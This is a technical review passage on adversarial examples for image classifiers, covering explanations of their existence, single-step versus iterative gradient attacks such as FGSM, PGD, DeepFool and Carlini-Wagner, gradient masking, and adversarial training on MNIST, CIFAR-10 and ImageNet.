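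In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all these networks resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. On this account, different training runs arrive at similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one set of weights is roughly aligned with the others. The higher agreement for softmax regression, which is linear, fits this explanation, but they concede that it does not explain all the shared mistakes. The figures also don't establish that linearity is the cause, since networks that had learned the same misleading patterns for another reason would also agree.

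### Does the clean score grow too?

The effect of a shift of 10.5 depends on the size of the score before the attack. Tanay and Griffin object that if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values as n grows, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n. The ratio of the shift to the score then stays constant, so extra inputs give the attacker no advantage.

They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, both at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little random noise added to each set. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The large images have 51 times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel was 0.16 in both cases.

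The objection holds when the terms of w·x reinforce each other, as they do in an enlarged digit, where each new pixel repeats its neighbours. When the terms mostly cancel, the clean score grows only like √n while the aligned shift still grows like n, so extra inputs do help the attacker.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct a different part of the 2014 argument, the assumption that a network's weights stay the same size as n grows. Training normally starts with random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps the signal at a steady strength from layer to layer. The aligned shift is then about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. For the image with 150,528 numbers, this gives weights of about 0.0026 and a shift of 2.7 instead of 10.5. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples n but only doubles the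 shift. The clean score does not grow with n under this scaling, so larger inputs still make an untrained network more vulnerable.

They proved that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows like √n at the start of training for a wide range of ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks or residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. To study trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, but the gradient norm and the networks' vulnerability both grew like √n.

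This seems to contradict the result for the enlarged digits, since neither group added any information to the images. The likely difference is regularisation, which discourages a classifier from responding strongly to small changes. Tanay and Griffin regularised their support vector machine. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regularised their networks by training them on adversarial examples, the effect of image size weakened and eventually vanished, though by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall. A large input therefore makes vulnerability possible, but how vulnerable the classifier is depends on how it learns its weights.

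The same paper supports the linear approximation itself. It trained networks on CIFAR-10 by six methods at many strengths and attacked them with an iterative method. Whichever training method was used, the average gradient norm almost determined how many images' classifications the attack could change. The perturbations were at most 0.5% of the pixel range, so this is strong evidence for very small budgets but little evidence about an ε of 0.25. During training, the gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

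### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. In its 100-by-100-pixel images, the left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the entire right half grey, and a person would then also hesitate between the classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension alone are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

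Another explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place, but the angle at which it crosses hardly affects accuracy. If the boundary is almost parallel to the sheet, every image is close to it, and a small step off the sheet changes the label.

A linear classifier's tilt can be measured as the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. This angle indicates how strong the adversarial examples are. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the class averages and one millionth in another direction. Tilting the boundary along the second direction, from 10% to 90% of a right angle, changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the data,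 but brings the average image of each class about six times closer to the boundary.

In their experiments, regularisation controlled the tilt. With strong regularisation, the angle between the weights of a support vector machine separating 3s from 7s and those of the nearest-centroid classifier was only 4.8% of a right angle. With weak regularisation it was 92%, and the test error was higher than at intermediate settings. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained without regularisation. The classifier fitted all the noise images, the angle grew to 97% of a right angle, and barely visible static was enough to fool the classifier. This static looked like the panda perturbation, even though the classifier was linear.

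By contrast, the perturbations that fool well-regularised linear models on MNIST are easy to see. Tanay and Griffin also dispute the claim that the 2014 pattern for 3s and 7s looks unrelated to the digits. They think it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. They conclude that linear models on MNIST are poor evidence about deep networks on photographs.

They also hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting, but they did not test this on a deep network. Their own results complicate the overfitting part. Two standard ways of rescaling the pixels lowered the support vector machine's test error to 1.2% and 1.5%, yet its weights were then at 95% and 100% of a right angle, so a classifier can tilt severely and still do better on new data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial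 examples removes the tilt, which would explain why attacks on networks trained this way produce images closer to real ones.

### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

Relying on a direction of low variance can even be the best choice. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers as input. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Used alone, the first number gives the right class about 84% of the time, and the second practically always does. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance. The weights are then 1 and 1,000, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second number, and an attacker who shifts that number by 0.2 reverses the answer.

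In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image datasets contain many such patterns. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns useful features whether or not they are robust.

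In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a different class as a target, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. A perturbed image of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the new training set looks mislabelled to a human. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

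| Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, target chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because everything a human can see in its training images points consistently to the wrong class. The network could only have learned to label real cats from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that real cats share. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are meaningless pockets or a product of overfitting.

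These shared patterns offer a second explanation of why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on relabelled images made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes shared mistakes to similar linear weights, whereas this explanation attributes them to similar features of the data. The two are compatible, since networks that rely on the same features will tend to have similar gradients.

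In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that robustness depends partly on the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under an attack with a budget of 8/255, their network was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They attribute the low accuracy to fragile features that remain in the supposedly robust images.

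Some adversarial examples don't exploit fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, and that a network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. Crawford and colleagues call these cases "adversarial bugs". To count them, they trained four more networks for each network under attack, with the same design but different random starting weights. If a perturbation barely changes the answers of the other four, it probably exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when only small perturbations were allowed, while fragile features dominated when larger ones were allowed.

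Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time after random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. Examples designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. All these attacks were iterative, so the proportions may differ for a single-step attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are entangled with patterns that people can recognise, so the boundary between fragile and robust features may be blurred.

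### One gradient step on a random network

A network with random weights has learned no features and cannot have overfitted. If one gradient step still changes its answer, neither explanation is necessary. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that it does. Their network has n inputs and k hidden units:

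f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k.

The function ψ is the nonlinearity, such as ReLU. Each weight vector wⱼ has n independent normal entries with variance 1/n, so its length is close to 1, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The input has length √n, so its components have a typical size of 1.

The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability.

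1. The output has constant size. The random signs make most of the k terms cancel, and dividing by √k removes the growth that remains. For ReLU, f(x) is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.71.
2. The input gradient has constant length, which for ReLU is also about 0.71.
3. The gradient barely changes over distances well below √n. For a smooth ψ, a move of length R changes it by at most about R/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

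By the first two facts, the linear approximation reaches zero after a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂, which is typically about 1 regardless of the number of inputs. By the third fact, the approximation is still accurate at that distance. If the gradient changes by less than 10% of its length along the way, the true change in the output differs from the predicted change by less than 10%, so a slightly longer step is certain to flip the sign.

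With 150,528 components, the input x has length 388. Under the linear approximation, a step of length 3, less than 1% of the input's length, flips the sign of the output for about 99.7% of random ReLU networks. The theorem uses a step along the gradient, but the gradient is stable in every direction around x, so a step along the gradient's sign should also work, changing each component by about 0.01.

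The third fact needs a separate argument for ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so no second derivative there. A hidden unit alters the gradient only when it switches on or off. Its input wⱼ·x typically has size 1, and a perturbation of length R shifts it by only about R/√n, so few units are close enough to zero to switch.

For smooth nonlinearities, the theorem covers almost any width up to nearly exponential in n. For ReLU, the number of hidden units has to be somewhat larger than n and smaller than about exp(n^0.24). Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham had already shown that several gradient steps succeed when ReLU networks are much narrower than n, so neither result covers ReLU networks with widths around n or exponential in n. Bubeck and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 pairs of network and input per setting. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden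 units, a gradient step flipped the sign every time. The same happened in large enough networks with up to six hidden layers.

### Wider, deeper and trained networks

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and proved the result for networks of any fixed depth and a much broader class of nonlinearities. Their key change was to show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction in which the attacker moves, rather than everywhere around x. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. They separated the part of the weights that the input and gradient reveal from the part that remains independent, and treated the second part as freshly drawn.

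Extremely deep networks can behave differently. Montanari and Wu cite an example by Peter Bartlett and colleagues of a random network, exponentially deep in n, whose output is so close to constant that a gradient step cannot change its sign. That network is useless as a classifier because it gives every input the same label. Nobody has settled whether a single step works on very deep random networks that use both labels. These networks do have adversarial examples, because in high dimensions, if each label covers a fixed share of the sphere of possible inputs, almost every point on the sphere lies close to the boundary between them. But this geometric argument does not provide a way to find the boundary, and Montanari and Wu expect the function to become rougher with depth, which would make one gradient step less reliable.

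Much less has been proved about trained networks. According to Montanari and Wu, Gal Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable. The proof assumes that training ends with every training example classified correctly, and that the number of training examples is at most about √n, where n is the number of inputs. MNIST has 784 inputs, so the limit would be about 28 images, but its training set has 60,000.

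The theorems also simplify the attack. They fix the input without regard to the weights, whereas training adjusts the weights to particular images and pushes their scores away from the boundary. They assume two classes and no correct label, so the attack succeeds if it changes the sign of the output, whether or not the new answer is wrong. Their random weights also exclude the networks most likely to resist, which are those trained on adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues point out that such training can make a network fairly robust to a single gradient step, although attacks that take several steps may still break it.

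## When is one linear step not enough?

The theorems on random networks hold because the input gradient barely changes over the length of the step. The same condition determines whether a single step works on any other network, and Bubeck and colleagues prove a short lemma that states this condition precisely.

### How far the linear approximation holds

Take an ℓ2 step of length ε along the gradient. Its predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂, and the lemma limits how far the actual gain can stray from that:

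|actual gain − ε‖g‖₂| ≤ εD.

Here D is the largest difference, in ℓ2 norm, between g and the gradient at any point within ε of x. To prove it, we can follow the loss along the straight line from x to x + δ, which has length ε. At the start, the loss rises by ‖g‖₂ per unit of distance. Further along, the rate differs from this by at most D, because the gradient has changed by at most D. The same argument works for the sign step if we measure the change in the gradient in the ℓ1 norm.

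If D is a tenth of ‖g‖₂, the prediction is off by at most a tenth. If D is larger than ‖g‖₂, the bound no longer rules out a fall in the loss. An attacker can't compute D for a real network, because that would require checking the gradient everywhere within the budget, but one forward pass at x + δ shows whether the loss rose as predicted.

Suppose a loss depends on one input, and its change from the starting value is L(δ) = 2δ − 5δ². The budget is 0.5. The slope at zero is 2, so the linear approximation predicts that a full step will raise the loss by 1. But L(0.5) = 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the attack lowers the loss. The slope falls from 2 to −3 over the step, a change of 5, so the lemma bounds the error at 2.5. The actual error is 1.25.

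The true peak is at δ = 0.2, where the gain is 0.2. An attacker who moves 0.1 at a time and recomputes the slope after each step finds a slope of 2 at the start, 1 after the first step and 0 after the second, and so stops at the peak. Steps of 0.15 would alternate forever between δ = 0.15 and δ = 0.3, on either side of the peak, so some iterative attacks shrink their steps as they go.

### Shortening the step

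The fix that needs the least computation keeps the direction and searches for a better step length. Attackers of radio classifiers, for instance, find this length by bisection. This works in the one-input example because there is only one line to search. With thousands of inputs, the line along the first gradient may not pass through the region the attacker wants to reach.

Carlini and Wagner used this search for the sign method when they compared attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted a success if any value of ε produced the chosen label. The single step succeeded on 100% of the MNIST images and 99% of the CIFAR-10 images when the target was the easiest wrong class, on 42% and 51% when it was a random wrong class, and on 0% and 1% when it was the hardest. Repeated sign steps succeeded on every image in all six tests.

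One linear step can fail even when the attacker accepts any wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that, on some datasets, the sign method left some images correctly classified however large they made ε.

### Linearising again at each new point

The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2016, solves the linearised problem afresh after every small step:

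xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x.

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. The experiments used α = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer. This gave 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε without making the experiments too slow.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the same procedure from a random point within the budget. Most papers that mention PGD now mean this attack. On MNIST, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than that.

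If the loss has many local maxima, projected gradient descent (PGD) could get stuck at one where the loss is still low. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart, and the directions to them from the image were close to perpendicular, yet their loss values were almost the same. The paper conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

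This has held up well for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they trained to resist PGD. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) report that the accuracy claimed for each network under attack fell only slightly in the best later evaluation, from 89.6% to 88.0% on MNIST and from 44.7% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10. But they also point to a defence called Ensemble Diversity, against which projected-gradient attacks all fail in a similar way. Restarting an attack many times helps little if every run has the same weakness.

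Dong and colleagues changed the direction of each step instead of the starting point. Their momentum method keeps a running total of past gradients,

mₖ₊₁ = μmₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)/‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)‖₁,

and moves by α sign(mₖ₊₁). The factor μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and μ = 0 gives back the basic iterative method. Gradients vary a good deal in size from one iteration to the next, so dividing by the norm stops a single large one from dominating the total. The running total carries the attack over small bumps that would stop plain iteration. Its main benefit, though, shows up on networks the attacker has never seen.

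### Linearising the boundary

All these attacks climb the loss within a fixed budget. DeepFool asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and it linearises the classifier's scores to find it. With two classes and a score f whose sign gives the label, the nearest point at which the linearised score is zero lies at

δ = −f(x) ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂².

If f(x) = 0.5 and the gradient is (3, −4, 0), the step is (−0.06, 0.08, 0), which has length 0.1. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the shortest route to the boundary. For a network, the attacker recomputes the score and gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The attacker also multiplies the total step by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary.

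With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. This avoids the loss gradient's bias towards the class with the second-highest score. If the perturbation is measured in a different norm, the dual of that norm replaces the ℓ2 norm in the division.

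DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for the sign method. That 25-fold gap overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the sign step is designed for ℓ∞ and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. Measured in ℓ∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were two to three times smaller than the sign method's.

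Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower and finds smaller perturbations still. For a target class t it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z − Zₜ, 0),

where Zₜ is the target's logit at x + δ and Z is the largest of the other logits. The second term vanishes as soon as the target wins, which leaves the attack free to shrink δ. To keep pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w. A binary search finds the price c. In their comparison of possible objectives they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

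The choice of logits over cross-entropy matters because, between an image and its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability stays near zero for most of the distance and then rises sharply. The average gradient of their cross-entropy objective was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. Of the seven objectives they tried, cross-entropy gave the worst results.

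| Average ℓ2 distance, untargeted or easiest target | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Later attacks of this kind try to get similar results with less computation. The attack of Pintor and colleagues alternates between adjusting ε and taking a projected gradient step within it. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the gap between the scores by the dual norm of that gap's gradient. This estimate again uses the linear approximation. After that, the attack shrinks ε while the predicted label is wrong and enlarges it when the label is correct again. It returns a distance for each input, so one run gives the classifier's accuracy at every perturbation budget.

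### One step against many on the same network

The best-known comparisons come from 2016 and 2017 and use Inception v3, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet without any defence. They no longer describe current classifiers, but they clearly show how the two kinds of attack differ.

| Test on Inception v3 | Single sign step | Repeated sign steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues: away from the true class, ε = 16 | 65% | 78% |
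| Kurakin and colleagues: towards the least likely class, any error counts, ε = 16 | 70.5% | 99.3% |
| Dong and colleagues: away from the true class | 72.3% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner: random target class, any ε | 2% | 99% |
| Carlini and Wagner: least likely class as target, any ε | 0% | 98% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable between teams. Kurakin and colleagues count every error, including the 22% or so of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Their 78% is also lower than the 100% that Dong and colleagues got from the same kind of attack on the same network design, so details of the set-up matter too.

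A larger budget did little to strengthen the single-step attack. The attack halved Inception v3's accuracy at ε = 2, and accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε = 32. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero, but by then the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. For the step towards the least likely class, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. Similarly, a longer step overshoots the peak in the quadratic example.

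Carlini and Wagner's results also suggest overshooting. When they could choose both ε and the easiest of many wrong classes, a single step fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 images, with an average ε of 0.004, about one brightness level. Much of the single step's failure at ε = 16 therefore probably comes from the step being too long. No ε makes it reach a chosen class, so that failure comes from its direction.

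### Why surviving a single step proves little

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a version of Inception v3 on single-step adversarial images. Under a single step towards the least likely class with ε = 16, it classified 73.9% of images correctly, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Under the iterative version of the attack, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network. Testing only with single steps would therefore have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

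In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found gradient masking in this network. Harmful perturbations still existed, but the loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient there no longer pointed towards them.

Even a small ripple in the loss can send a single linear step the wrong way. Suppose a classifier has one input, and changing it by δ changes the loss by L(δ) = δ − 0.1 sin(20δ), an upward slope with a small ripple on it. The ripple makes the slope −1 at δ = 0, so with a budget of 0.5, a single step goes to −0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.55, although a step to 0.5 would have raised it by 0.55. Taking steps of 0.1 from zero doesn't help, because the slope is upward at −0.1 and the attacker steps straight back. Starting from a random point within the budget usually sends the attacker in the right direction, because the slope is upward at about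 two-thirds of those points.

The single-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues makes a small random move before computing the gradient. It beat the ordinary sign method at the same perturbation size, on both undefended and adversarially trained networks. Random starts help iterative attacks too. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which follows *DeepFool* in linearising the boundary, restarts from random points at half the distance of the best perturbation so far. The paper recommends this especially against networks trained for robustness.

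Tramèr and colleagues also measured the masking. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single step achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, and on the adversarially trained one only 7%. (The paper says the step "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", but the drop to 7% makes sense only if these figures are shares of that loss.) With adversarial training, the cosine of the angle between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not shrunk.

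Masking also shows up when an attacker who knows less about the network does better. A white-box single step made the adversarially trained network misclassify 26.6% of images, while perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4, with no access to the target, made it misclassify 36.3%. The white-box attack was therefore not finding the worst perturbations within the budget.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

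A single step can also fail when the loss is saturated. A tiny gradient is not a problem in itself, but limited numerical precision can round it to zero. When the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the other classes' probabilities are too small for the usual 32-bit format and become exactly zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and the attack stalls.

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, produced this effect. It divides the logits by a temperature, such as 100, during training but not afterwards, so the trained network's logits are about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured the average sum of absolute logits at 482, up from 5.8. The inventors of defensive distillation reported that it cut attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the logits directly, still succeeded on every image,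 and the average ℓ∞ distance they needed on MNIST rose only from 0.16 to 0.18.

Rounding explains only part of the failure. With the gradient restored by dividing the logits by the temperature again, the sign method still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Testing with stronger attacks

Some robustness results from single-step tests are clearly impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence by Uri Shaham and colleagues that had a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 when tested only with the sign method. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier could recognise the digit.

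Weak attacks can also mislead about progress in making a network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images perturbed with the sign method and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The benefit looked larger when measured with the sign method, which also did not show a loss of robustness after the first round of training.

The gap between one step and many is much smaller on networks whose gradients reliably show how to increase the loss. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD had an accuracy of 56.1% under the sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Their MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% under the sign method and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. They also found that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often linear enough for the sign method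 to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. A tester can't know in advance whether a network's gradients are reliable, so a single-step result is useful mainly when the attack succeeds.

Since different attacks fail for different reasons, Pintor and colleagues recommend testing with a diverse set of them. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, takes this approach and has become a standard benchmark for image classifiers. It runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so the strongest evaluations add attacks designed for the defence under test.

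### Where a single step still does well

Iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to one network, which can make them less likely to fool another. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 at ε = 16 and tested them on a second copy, trained from a different random start. Images from a single sign step fooled the second copy 56% of the time, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for its least-likely-class version.

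Those rates count only images that had already fooled the first network, and the iterative attacks fool it more often. The second network's error rate over all images was 52% for the single step, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the least-likely-class version. An attacker who can't filter the images first therefore gains almost nothing by choosing the single step over the basic iterative method.

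Adding momentum to an iterative attack removes most of the trade-off between fooling the attacked model and fooling other models. Dong and colleagues generated adversarial images using Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4, where a single step succeeded on 28.2% of images, plain iteration on 22.8% and iteration with momentum on 48.8%. Both iterative attacks succeeded on every image against Inception v3 itself. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) extends the method by adding up gradients from several points near the current one, spaced along the previous step's direction.

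Single-step perturbations also survive printing, photography and image processing better than iterative ones. In the printing experiment of Kurakin and colleagues, with ε = 16 and about 100 images per attack, Inception v3's accuracy on single-step images was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% in the photographs. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 49.0% on images from the basic iterative method, and from 1.0% to 60.0% on images from the least-likely-class version. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression also undid iterative attacks more often than single-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative perturbations depend on finer details, which the camera loses.

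The sign method's remaining advantage is speed. On GoogLeNet it took 80 milliseconds per image, while DeepFool took 800. On a small MNIST network, the sign method took 20 milliseconds, DeepFool 110, and the original L-BFGS attack more than 4 seconds. These differences are important in adversarial training, which needs new perturbations for every batch of examples, and wherever an attack has to keep up with a live signal. They hardly matter to someone attacking a single photograph, and Carlini and Wagner report that none of the attacks they compared took more than a few minutes.

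## What happens when a network is trained on single-step attacks?

The fast gradient method is cheap enough to attack every image a network trains on. Adversarial training does exactly this. At each update it attacks the network in its current state, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Ideally the weights θ would solve

minimise over θ the average of max J(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

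Single-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss after one sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(g), y).

Each update treats the perturbation as a constant because the sign function is flat except for its jump at zero. Its derivative therefore gives no information about how changing the weights would change the next attack.

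### Logistic regression and weight decay

For logistic regression the sign step reaches the inner maximum exactly, by lowering the margin m = y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, which minimises the average clean loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖₁ for some constant λ. Adversarial training instead subtracts its penalty from the margin, before computing the loss.

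Differentiating with respect to the weights shows why this matters. Weight decay pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the constant strength λ. In adversarial training the strength of the pull is

ε / (1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁)),

which depends on the example. If the margin is 2 and the attack removes 4, the pull is 0.88ε. If the margin is 10 and the attack removes 4, it is only 0.0025ε. The penalty fades once the classifier is confident even under attack.

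The penalty can fade for the whole training set only if the classes are far enough apart. An example's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is m/‖w‖₁. If some boundary leaves every example on the correct side and more than ε away, scaling up w and b drives the loss under attack towards zero. Otherwise, every boundary leaves some examples misclassified or within ε of it, and the penalty persists. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

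Weight decay overestimates the damage an attack can do even more when a network has many classes, because it treats each output as if the attacker could perturb it separately. On MNIST, adversarial training of a maxout network worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

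Tanner and colleagues analysed adversarial training of linear classifiers on data whose features differ in variance and in how easily an attacker can change them. They found that a classifier can defend some directions without losing clean accuracy, but that defending others reduces it.

### The first results on MNIST

As Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped, adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary images, lowering their maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four of five runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This average was the best published result for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from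 an earlier 0.79%.

The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did make a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Perturbations computed on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This may have been a sign of gradient masking. The team tested the adversarially trained network only against single-step attacks.

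### When the perturbation gives away the label

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet in 2016. Each batch contained 16 clean and 16 perturbed images. They drew a new ε for every image, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. Adversarial training now lowered clean accuracy by a little under one percentage point, instead of improving it. They attribute this to adversarial training acting as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset, whereas networks on ImageNet still made many errors on the training set.

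A network both trained and tested with the sign method had implausibly good results, with 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on attacked images at ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This effect is called label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step turns that label into a simple, predictable pattern, which the network can learn to recognise and use to identify the class. Logistic regression is the extreme case, with just one pattern per class.

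Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterative, presumably because iterative perturbations are more varied. The effect had been too small to notice on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted class instead of the true one when testing, but training with the predicted class hardly helped. It gave 40.9% accuracy under the sign method at ε = 8, against 37.9% with no adversarial training. Training on steps towards a random class or the least likely class raised accuracy to about 76%, and they preferred these two methods.

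### Weakening the attack instead of resisting it

Avoiding label leaking did not make the networks robust. The ImageNet network trained on steps towards the least likely class still failed almost completely against the iterative version of that attack. Tramèr and colleagues explained this by noting that single-step training has two solutions. The network can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or its loss can curve so that the single step barely raises it, which is gradient masking. Both solutions make the training loss small, so minimising that loss does not favour robustness over masking.

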